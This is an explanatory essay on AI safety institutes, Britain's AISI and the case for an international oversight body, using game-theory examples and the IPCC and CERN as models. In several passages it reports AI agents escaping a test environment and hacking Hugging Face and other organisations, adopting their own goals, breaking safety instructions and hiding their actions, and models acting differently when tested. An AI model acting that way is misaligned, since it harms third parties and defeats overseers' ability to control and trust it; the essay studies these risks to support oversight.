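# An international AI safety institute, and whether Britain can lead on AI safety research and regulation

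## What is an AI safety institute, and how did Britain come to found the first?

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests the most capable AI systems for serious risks, usually without any power to make or enforce rules. Britain launched the first on 2 November 2023, by which time the American government had announced its own. The British institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. Both names are abbreviated to AISI. Many people have since proposed an international institute, either to test systems on behalf of many states or to hold companies and governments to common rules. British ministers have said they want Britain to lead. Whether a mid-sized state with few leading AI developers can do so depends on what such an institute is for and what leading means.

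### What the institute tests

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program produced by training on very large amounts of data. A general-purpose one, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, summarise a contract or answer a chemistry question, though nobody built it specifically for those jobs. Because the frontier moves, a good test of last year's models may reveal little about this year's, and an institute never finishes its work. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, acknowledges that people dispute the term "frontier AI". It also includes narrow systems, which do a single task, in the institute's scope where the potential for harm is high.

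An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Ministers decided that the institute would not aim to designate any system as safe. That caution was justified, because failing to get a dangerous answer out of a model does not prove that the model cannot give one. Somebody with more time or a better prompt might succeed. The government called the resulting underestimates of what models can do the "evaluation-capability gap" and listed it among the problems that the institute might research.

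Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that blocks certain answers. In 2023 the UK government judged that existing safeguards could not stop a determined person from misusing AI systems. Such a person could break the safeguards or exploit poor protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The government planned tests ranging from automated and manual attacks on whole systems to close study of a single safeguard.

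Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Evaluators want to detect the risk before it happens, so they look for abilities that would make it possible: deceiving human operators, self-copying without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. The government also wanted to track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones. People disagreed from the start about how seriously to take these risks. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called loss of control an unlikely and extreme case, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recorded sceptics' complaints that those who gave such warnings had not explained how the harm would come about, and that the warnings drew attention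 away from jobs and discrimination.

### Four kinds of body

If, a week before an AI model's release, evaluators find that the model gives working advice on making a nerve agent, what happens next depends on who employs the evaluators.

Staff at a research institute can tell the company and ministers what they find, and perhaps publish it, but they cannot delay the release. According to its founding document, AISI is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. It also depends on companies for access. Australia later chose much the same design. In the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the planned institute monitors, tests, shares information and gives regulators independent advice, while agencies and regulators remain responsible for dealing with harms in their own fields.

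A standards body writes methods. It could specify how to run the nerve-agent test, how many attempts to make and what to record, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract requires it.

A regulator with statutory powers can require a company to hand over its model, order it to delay a release, or fine it. Britain already has regulators for medicines, nuclear safety and competition, and the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records that all three had begun to look at AI within their own fields by September 2023.

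International organisations have only the powers that states give them, and these vary widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research and advises governments but cannot bind them. The International Civil Aviation Organization monitors whether states' own aviation rules meet common standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes further and monitors access to nuclear materials. Chatham House reviewed all three as possible models for AI, and noted the objection that AI's ingredients are much less specific than nuclear material and so harder to monitor. An "international AI safety institute" could therefore mean a panel of scientists, a shared laboratory or an inspectorate, and someone who supports one of these may well oppose another.

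### From taskforce to institute

AISI's earliest predecessor was the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government committed £100 million in April 2023 (a "foundation model" is a large general-purpose model). The taskforce was mainly industrial policy, with safety as a secondary aim. The law firm Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) described its purpose as developing safe and reliable models to rival ChatGPT and building "sovereign" national capabilities.

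By June the emphasis had shifted to safety. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, presented the same £100 million as more money for AI safety than any other government had dedicated. He announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give early or priority access to their models for research and safety. He wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

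Six days later the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and act with the speed and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. He also agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. In a progress report that the UK government published in September, he wrote that the science department, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

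On 7 September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. Its advisers by then included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director.

Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society on 26 October. He argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations building it, which had an incentive to compete and did not always understand what their models might become able to do. They should not be "marking their own homework", he said, and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood, and concluded that government should first build the capacity to test. This was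 an argument against early legislation as well as for the institute, but a government can test models and also oblige companies to submit them. A law that requires access or the reporting of accidents needs less scientific certainty than one that sets a limit on dangerous capabilities.

The launch came on 2 November, the second day of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test new models before and after their release, and had already agreed partnerships with its American counterpart and with Singapore. Hogarth stayed as chair and the taskforce's researchers became the first staff. In the founding document ministers gave them three functions:

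- to develop and run evaluations;
- to carry out basic research on AI safety, partly because evaluations alone may not reveal every risk;
- to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public, on a voluntary basis.

The early evaluations would cover four subjects. One was dual-use capabilities, which are skills in biology, chemistry or hacking that could help an attacker as well as a scientist. Another was societal impacts, including biased outputs, psychological harm and damage to democracy. The other two were the strength of safeguards and loss of control.

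The taskforce had also been responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed in the department as policy functions, so the testers no longer had to promote the technology they were testing, though they still answered to a minister who did. The government told the Commons on 9 November that the body was the world's first permanent AI safety institute and that its funding was confirmed for the rest of the decade (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The founding document made that funding conditional on the institute demonstrating a continuing need for it.

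### How international was it meant to be?

Ministers had suggested going beyond a national body. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that the taskforce could develop expertise to offer internationally, as The Independent reported. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in one speech that Britain was considering creating an international body like the IPCC to govern AI, according to the technology news site Sifted. The comparison is loose, since the IPCC has no governing role. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, four days after Sunak's announcement, Donelan spoke of taking the taskforce's work "to the world".

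These remarks mix at least two ideas: a British service for other countries, and a body that several countries own. Sunak kept them apart. The institute would be British and would make its work available to everyone, while a separate panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, would write a report on the state of AI science. He modelled the panel, not the institute, on the IPCC. The founding document kept this separation. The institute would provide the report's secretariat, Bengio would chair the writing group, and the report would summarise existing research without recommending policy. No other state received a vote on how the institute would be run. On the day of Sunak's speech, Chatham House thought that AISI might one day lead to an independent, IPCC-like body, but considered it a long way from a model of global governance.

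### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

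Kyle played down the break, saying in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the plans of 2023, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for evaluation. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told MPs that he very much saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety". Kyle may still have been right about where the staff spent most of their time, and Hogarth, who remained chair, also said that the focus had been on security from the start. But the written remit narrowed, and Kyle assigned bias to other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical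 and social remedies for discrimination.

The meaning of "security" also changed. In the 2023 document, security was already in scope, but it meant protecting AI systems from attack, theft and tampering. By 2025 it meant protecting the country from people who might use AI for weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud or abuse. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, which the critics considered dangerous in itself. Kyle (2025) described the partnership more narrowly in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that the two bodies worked together to assess what advanced models could do in the dual-use sciences. The partnership alone is weak evidence for the critics' reading, because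 assessing a model's risks does not commit anyone to deploying it.

Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit after the renaming. Kyle repeated to both Houses a warning, from the report that Bengio led, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether closed or open (open models have weights that anyone may download). The institute gained no power over companies. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the science department, and says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

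### Five tests of leadership

Sunak summed up his strategy in June 2023 as leading at home, leading overseas and leading change in public services. Chatham House tried to specify how Britain could lead overseas. Companies often follow European Union rules to keep access to its huge market, which experts call the Brussels effect. China sells cheap digital infrastructure that arguably ties buyers to its approach to regulation. Any "London effect" would at first have to rely on bringing people together and setting an example.

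Influence of that kind is easy to claim and hard to measure, so it helps to ask five separate questions.

1. Is the country's research good? Specialists elsewhere should be able to check its findings and want to build on them. Budgets and staff numbers are only inputs.
2. Does it have access to the newest models? What counts is whether its testers see a model before release, with enough time and technical depth to find problems, and whether the company can withdraw the arrangement at will. Excellent researchers who get a model on the same day as the public would fail here.
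3. Do others adopt its methods? Another government that founds an institute with a similar name has copied very little. One that runs the same tests, or accepts the first country's results in place of its own, has adopted a good deal.
4. Does it have binding rules at home? This requires a law that obliges frontier developers to do something, a penalty if they refuse, and enough reach to cover companies whose headquarters are abroad.
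5. Has it brought about agreements abroad? A summit or a joint declaration is a beginning. The stronger evidence is a specific promise from the states where the leading developers work, which those states would not otherwise have made and which outsiders can check.

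## Why would governments need such a body, and why an international one?

One reason for a national testing body is that AI companies know things about their models that outsiders don't. A developer knows what data went into its model, which safety problems its staff ran into, and how the model scored on internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an edition of the expert report that Bengio leads, companies keep much of this to themselves. They have some good reasons, since publishing the details can help competitors and attackers. The leading companies also have more capable systems in-house than the public can use, so outsiders who study the public product are studying a weaker system. Independent researchers cannot build their own copy because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

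A government in this position will struggle to write good rules or to tell whether companies follow them. A law that forces companies to disclose more would help, but the government would still need staff who can tell a sound test from a poor one. The UK government also pointed out in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell each other, and suggested that its institute could act as a go-between. If two companies each notice a faint sign of the same problem, they may never tell each other, but a public body that hears from both can put the signs together.

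Companies also do not bear all the harm that their accidents cause. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online store of AI software that had no role in designing the test. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

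When an AI company releases an unsafe model, some of the harm falls on people outside the company, which economists call an externality. Even a company with decent, well-informed managers will tend to spend too little on safety, because it weighs the whole cost of delay against only part of the harm. Competition makes this worse, since a company that holds a model back for another month of tests may lose customers to one that does not. The usual remedy is liability law, which makes companies compensate their victims. But courts may find it hard to trace an injury to one design choice, and the developer, the firm that built an application on the model and the user may all share the blame. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe.

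Finally, companies judge their own products. When a developer decides that a remaining risk is acceptable, outsiders have no established way to check that decision before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK government complained in 2023 that outsiders also could not verify the results of companies' own tests. Private auditors could provide some independence, but the company would often choose and pay them, and most lack the secret knowledge needed to assess weapons risks.

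An institute without legal powers can narrow the gap in knowledge and give a second opinion, but it does little about the externality. A company that learns from the institute that its model endangers other people still has only a weak reason to delay, unless a law, a customer or bad publicity gives it a stronger one.

### Why one country's care is not enough

Most countries use AI built in other countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, American developers produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%. Other governments can restrict a foreign model at home, but that does not protect their hospitals from a hacker abroad who uses it.

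Twenty-two leaders asked UN members on 21 September 2026 to explore creating an international institution (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It would set standards, enable outsiders to verify that states and companies keep to agreements, and convene states when AI systems cross set capability thresholds. The call is not binding, and the United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain has since said it will seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

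About 400 scientists made a narrower request in October, covered in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted an international body to set containment standards (rules for keeping powerful models sealed off) and register serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two signatories, did not sign. He sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering faults rather than signs of a threat to human survival, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). He may be right about the incidents, but containment standards would also help against engineering faults.

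Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he supported the leaders' call because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore require international cooperation. Cross-border risks alone don't establish the need for an international body, since separate national institutes could protect everyone if every government had good reason to control its own developers. But a country that requires developers to take care may lose ground to one that doesn't. Companies can move to wherever the rules are lightest, and governments that see AI as a source of wealth and military strength hesitate to slow their own developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that racing ahead without safeguards doesn't make a country more secure, because the danger spreads beyond anyone's control. A country that races ahead does endanger itself, but the risk it faces may be too small to make it more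 careful.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each have one national developer. Each government can require its developer to test its models, which costs 6, including the delay. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be billions of pounds a year. An untested developer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs each country 40, wherever it begins. So an untested developer costs its own country 4 on average, and the other country 4 as well. For simplicity, the two developers' risks add up, and testing removes a developer's risk entirely.

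If both governments require testing, each loses 6. If neither does, each loses 8, half of it because of the other country's developer. If only one requires testing, it loses 6 to the tests and 4 to risk from abroad, for a total of 10, while the other country loses only 4.

Each government is therefore tempted not to test. If the other country tests, a government loses 6 by testing and 4 by not testing. If the other country does not test, it loses 10 by testing and 8 by not testing. Either way, it loses 2 less by not testing, so both governments skip the tests and lose 8 each, although each would have lost only 6 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, uses the same term for AI and describes the dilemma as a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce a bargain.

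The result depends heavily on how much risk an untested developer adds.

| Added risk from each untested developer | Both test | Neither tests | Only one tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −6 each | −4 each | −8 for the tester, −2 for the other |
| 10 points | −6 each | −8 each | −10 for the tester, −4 for the other |
| 20 points | −6 each | −16 each | −14 for the tester, −8 for the other |

If the added risk is 5 points, a government that requires tests saves each country 2, or 4 in total, at a cost of 6. A treaty requiring tests would therefore leave both countries worse off. If the added risk is 20 points, a government that requires tests saves its own country 8 for the same cost of 6, so it will require them whatever the other government does. The dilemma exists only when the added risk is between 7.5 points, above which testing is worth the cost for the two countries together, and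 15 points, above which it is worth the cost for one country acting alone.

An agreement is worthwhile in more cases when an accident would also harm countries without frontier developers. At 5 points, a test saves 2 for every country exposed to the accident, so if four countries are exposed it saves 8 and is worth its cost of 6. The two countries with developers would still decline to test if they looked only at their own losses. This is a reason to give countries without frontier developers a place in the negotiations, though they may have little to offer in return.

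Researchers have found the same dependence on risk in more elaborate models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two careless players do better than two careful ones in any single round, as in the 5-point row. Over the whole race, two players who are always careful get 59 each, while two who are always careless get 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The careless pair therefore does worse than the careful pair once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%.

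In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's models get ahead of the safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, meaning that neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone. When the risk is high, restraint is the only one. When it is moderate, both are possible, which is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma above. The companies in this model can watch each other and respond, whereas the governments in the two-country game choose once. Secrecy weakens restraint, because a company that can hide new capabilities for a time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. The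 model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

States' beliefs about the risk may matter most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two powers that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and varies how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be. When the states are evenly matched and not worried enough, both race. If they think the catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing serves each state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence for now. The paper's claim that governments are moving towards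 the point where a pause makes sense therefore needs more support than the opinion polls and open letters it cites, though the logic of the model does not depend on that claim.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race but neither trusts the other to stop. The two-country game, at 10 points of added risk, becomes such a case if 3 of the 6 that a country loses by testing is ground lost to a careless rival, so that it loses those 3 only when the other does not test. If both test, each loses 3, which is less than the 4 it would lose by cheating. Neither then wants to cheat, but neither wants to go first, because a country that tests alone loses 10, compared with 8 if neither tests. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios based on game theory, treats the adoption of safe practices in this way and capability races as prisoner's dilemmas.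 The distinction is fragile, because if the cheat also gains the 3 that the careful country loses, it loses only 1 by cheating, and each country again has a reason to cheat.

### What evidence can do and what inspection can do

Unlike the two governments in the game, real governments have to guess how large the risk is. Suppose the true figure is 20 points but both believe it is 5. Neither requires testing, and each loses 16 points. A panel of scientists whom both trust could solve this problem just by correcting the mistake, because each government would then require testing for its own sake and no inspections would be needed.

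Now suppose that the true figure is 10 and both governments know it. More research will not help them, because they already agree that both would gain from testing, yet each can still save 2 by cheating. Inspection backed by a penalty can change that choice if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 2. If the penalty is 10, inspectors need more than a one in five chance of catching a cheat; if it is 4, they need more than a one in two chance. If the penalty is below 2, even perfect inspection would not deter anyone. Whether inspectors could reliably find an untested model is a separate, technical problem.

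No world government can fine a state for cheating, so the only penalty may be that the agreement collapses. In the example, a collapse costs the cheat 2 a year, because it loses 8 instead of 6. A country that cheats for three years before anyone notices has gained 6, and the agreement must then stay collapsed for another three years to cancel that gain. Slow detection can therefore ruin an agreement even if every cheat is eventually caught.

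New evidence can also make an agreement necessary where none was before. If research raises both governments' estimates from 5 points to 10, testing is no longer pointless, but they need a treaty and inspectors. A fall from 20 to 10 also creates a need for an agreement, because governments that used to test unprompted now have a reason to stop. A shared laboratory could help by making tests cheaper. If common methods and pooled staff brought the cost below 4, each country would test unprompted at 10 points.

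Britain and the United States openly disagreed about this in late 2026. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that AISI believed, though not with certainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Donald Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a priority, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the two leaders differ mainly over the size of the risk, an assessment that both trust might bring them closer. If Trump's main worry is that caution would let China take the lead, an assessment would help much less, because he would also need inspectors to confirm that China was holding back.

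### Objections to a central body

Many critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, expect that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would be more vulnerable to capture than the IAEA itself, because technology companies have strong commercial reasons to shape its work. They cite the Partnership on AI, which technology companies, academics and campaigners set up in 2016. The digital rights group Access Now left it in 2020 after concluding that it had failed to change the companies' attitudes. Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect companies that already dominate the market. That is plausible, because a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a start-up can.

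But leaving companies to test themselves gives them even more control. Public funding, published results and rules on conflicts of interest, such as those Hogarth accepted in 2023, would all help limit their influence over the body. Ownership by several states might also help, since a company would have to win over more than one government, but it would help less if companies could refuse to let the body see their models.

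A government test can also give false reassurance. AISI's policy of never calling a system safe only partly addresses this problem, because the public may not distinguish a tested model from a safe one, and a company can still advertise that the government tested its model.

In the game, the value of requiring tests depends heavily on their quality. If tests remove only half of a 10-point risk, they save each country 2 at a cost of 6, and requiring them wastes money. If they remove only half of a 20-point risk, a country that would have tested without being required to faces the prisoner's dilemma instead. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result using a model of two companies, a generalist and a specialist. Minimum safety requirements can backfire in this model, while well-targeted ones improve safety and leave both companies better off. The objection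 is therefore a good argument against weak tests, but a much less convincing one against testing in general.

Another worry is concentrated power. Roberts and colleagues argue that a central regime covering all of AI policy would need an "unprecedented set of powers", including access to private companies' work, and they conclude that states would not create one. They add that a fixed mandate would be brittle in such a fast-changing field. Even a modest agreement limits what a country may decide for itself and leaves less room to try different rules. These objections apply mostly to a body with a very broad remit. The 400 scientists asked for containment standards and a register of incidents, which require far less power than licensing every model. But a weak body may be unable to deter cheating. The international body could establish the facts and leave member states to decide on penalties.

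National institutes already exist, so an international one might duplicate their work. Ten laboratories that run the same biology test on the same model use up scarce experts and frustrate the company that has to help them. Still, a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, and governments will not always trust a result from a rival's laboratory. Some tests are also specific to one country. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* criticises the lack of an Indian body dedicated to checking whether models are safe in Indian languages and settings, and argues that the armed forces should not rely on a seller's own checks. An international laboratory could take over the tests that are the same everywhere, leaving national institutes more time for the rest.

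Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing bodies than create a central one. International organisations, standards bodies and industry groups already work on AI, and political scientists call such a loose collection a regime complex. When rivalry blocks progress in one forum, progress may continue in another. Their main precedent is climate policy, where governments turned to many smaller efforts after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed. They also think that agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks of AI, which weakens the case for a body that every state must join.

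They acknowledge that members of a loose system can shirk or break their promises, and that poorer campaign groups cannot attend every meeting. Several organisations write AI standards, so companies can "forum shop" for the one that suits them. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official complains more bluntly that no one is in charge when everyone is.

Overlap between organisations does more harm in inspection than in assessing evidence. Several panels can assess the same evidence, and a disagreement between them may reveal something that a single panel would have missed. But if three organisations can each certify that a country's developers have done their tests, a government that wants to cheat will choose the most lenient one.

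## Should an international institute assess the evidence, or run its own laboratory?

People who want an international AI institute often model it on the IPCC, which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, or on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which has run experiments since the 1950s. A scientific panel like the IPCC is much cheaper and quicker to set up than a laboratory, so the case for a laboratory depends on whether a panel that only reviews existing research would miss something governments need to know.

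### How the IPCC works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments decide which reports they want and agree an outline for each. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses the authors, who work unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

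Governments then approve the summary for policymakers. Their delegates go through it line by line with the authors, often for a week or more, until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that would contradict the full report. A government will find it hard to reject the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to them. But governments can also remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report.

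All of this takes years. The last full assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, and even the special report on 1.5°C of warming, which was urgent by the IPCC's standards, took about two and a half years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for two and a half years, the tasks would become 20 to 180 times as long. An AI report that took as long to produce would describe systems that most people had stopped using.

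Much of the IPCC's method would work at a higher speed. An institute doesn't need eight years to send a draft to outside reviewers, publish the replies and use words for uncertainty consistently (in IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%). Line-by-line approval is harder to speed up, because delegates have to consult their governments and any one of them can withhold agreement. Governments could limit it to a page or two of findings that change slowly, such as whether outsiders can check developers' safety claims, and let the scientists publish everything else.

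An AI panel should also be careful about copying the IPCC's caution. In 2007 the IPCC's ranges for sea-level rise left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster, because the published science could not support an estimate. The IPCC acknowledged the omission, but anyone who looked only at the ranges would have underestimated the danger. A panel that reported only what most AI experts accept could similarly understate the risk of loss of control, which deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

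### Two panels for AI

AI already has two panels of this sort. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026), published on 3 February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The team added an interim update that October because it thought the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). AISI still houses the report's secretariat, so the report's future depends partly on Britain's willingness to keep hosting it.

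The UN's panel has a firmer legal basis and a wider subject. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February for three-year terms. TradeArabia reported that they were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that the members come from 37 countries. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. Britain has one, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital technology.

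The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them. The UN panel also covers AI's benefits and its effects on jobs, schools, languages and human rights. It cannot assess military AI, including autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian uses. The panel interprets this limit as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, where that is a military matter.

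The panel has worked quickly. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. On 21 September it published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face that July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws two lessons from the incident. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which fits LeCun's view that the recent incidents were mainly engineering faults. The second, which the panel considers graver, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will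 stay controllable.

No government approved these conclusions, and the UN has no right to review them. The members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. They may still have ties to industry. Joëlle Barral came to the panel from Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese from the software company Salesforce. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the panel's claims to independence need more support, and that questions such as how a state should attract investment in AI are political, even though the panel's mandate is "non-political". This objection has some merit. The July report called a platform based at the UN a promising option for talks between developers, states and scientists, which comes close to recommending a policy that would benefit the panel's parent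 organisation. The objection is much weaker when applied to findings about what AI agents did in a particular incident.

Both panels review existing research, and neither can make a company answer questions. They also may not recommend what governments should do. This ban frustrates anyone who wants action, but it allows governments with different policies to accept the same facts.

However, governments should not count agreement between the two panels as two independent confirmations. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The UN panel also cites the International AI Safety Report as the source of its central difficulty, an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late.

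### What a panel cannot find out

A panel can only be as well informed as the research it reads. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, but this finding relied on experiments that other people had run. If a company notices something similar in an unreleased model and does not disclose it, a panel cannot learn about it by reading research.

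The UN panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that scientists still poorly understand how much danger private groups pose. It also found that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Solving these problems requires somebody to get hold of the models and design and run experiments, not just write better summaries.

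A panel with a modest research fund could ask several national institutes to run a missing test, then compare their results. The need for tests is therefore not enough to justify an international laboratory. But such a laboratory might serve countries that have no institute of their own. A government might also more readily accept results from a laboratory that it partly owns and where its own scientists work.

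### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and the laboratory came into being the next year. Physics was becoming too expensive for any one of them, and European science was still recovering from the war. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Each sends two delegates to the council, one representing its government and one representing science, but has one vote regardless of how much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority.

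The members jointly own the accelerators. Thousands of visiting physicists use them while universities elsewhere continue to pay their salaries, so the laboratory needs far fewer staff of its own than its experiments would otherwise require. The convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

CERN was founded without the United States or the Soviet Union, yet in 1959 it started up what was briefly the most powerful accelerator in the world. So mid-sized states have at least once caught up with superpowers in an expensive science by pooling their money. Unlike CERN, however, an international AI laboratory would need companies' permission to study their models, and it would be competing with private firms that hope to earn hundreds of billions from AI.

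### What people mean by a CERN for AI

In *A New National Purpose* (2023), the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a British laboratory called Sentinel, which would become the "brain" of both a national and an international AI regulator. Sentinel would develop ways to inspect and control advanced systems, and help Britain and its partners keep their understanding of AI close to the frontier. It might, for instance, judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years, and if so help to coordinate a slowdown. It would also fund research into kinds of AI that are easier to understand than large language models.

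Britain would begin alone and invite others to join, without charging them extra or using membership as leverage in other negotiations. Companies might at first share details of their models voluntarily. Later, member governments could refuse to buy a powerful model that had not gone through Sentinel's evaluations, and an international law could make membership compulsory for the largest developers. Sentinel would combine research with regulation because nobody yet knew which tests a regulator should require. But a company may be less candid with researchers who will also advise on its punishment.

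Elliot Jones examined a more international version in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays from Chatham House. States would found the laboratory together and supply its computers. It would concentrate on safety research that companies have little reason to pay for, and could produce shared tests, auditing tools and data sets for detecting bias. Jones thought it might be well placed to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do. He considered the option credible but warned that it might prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

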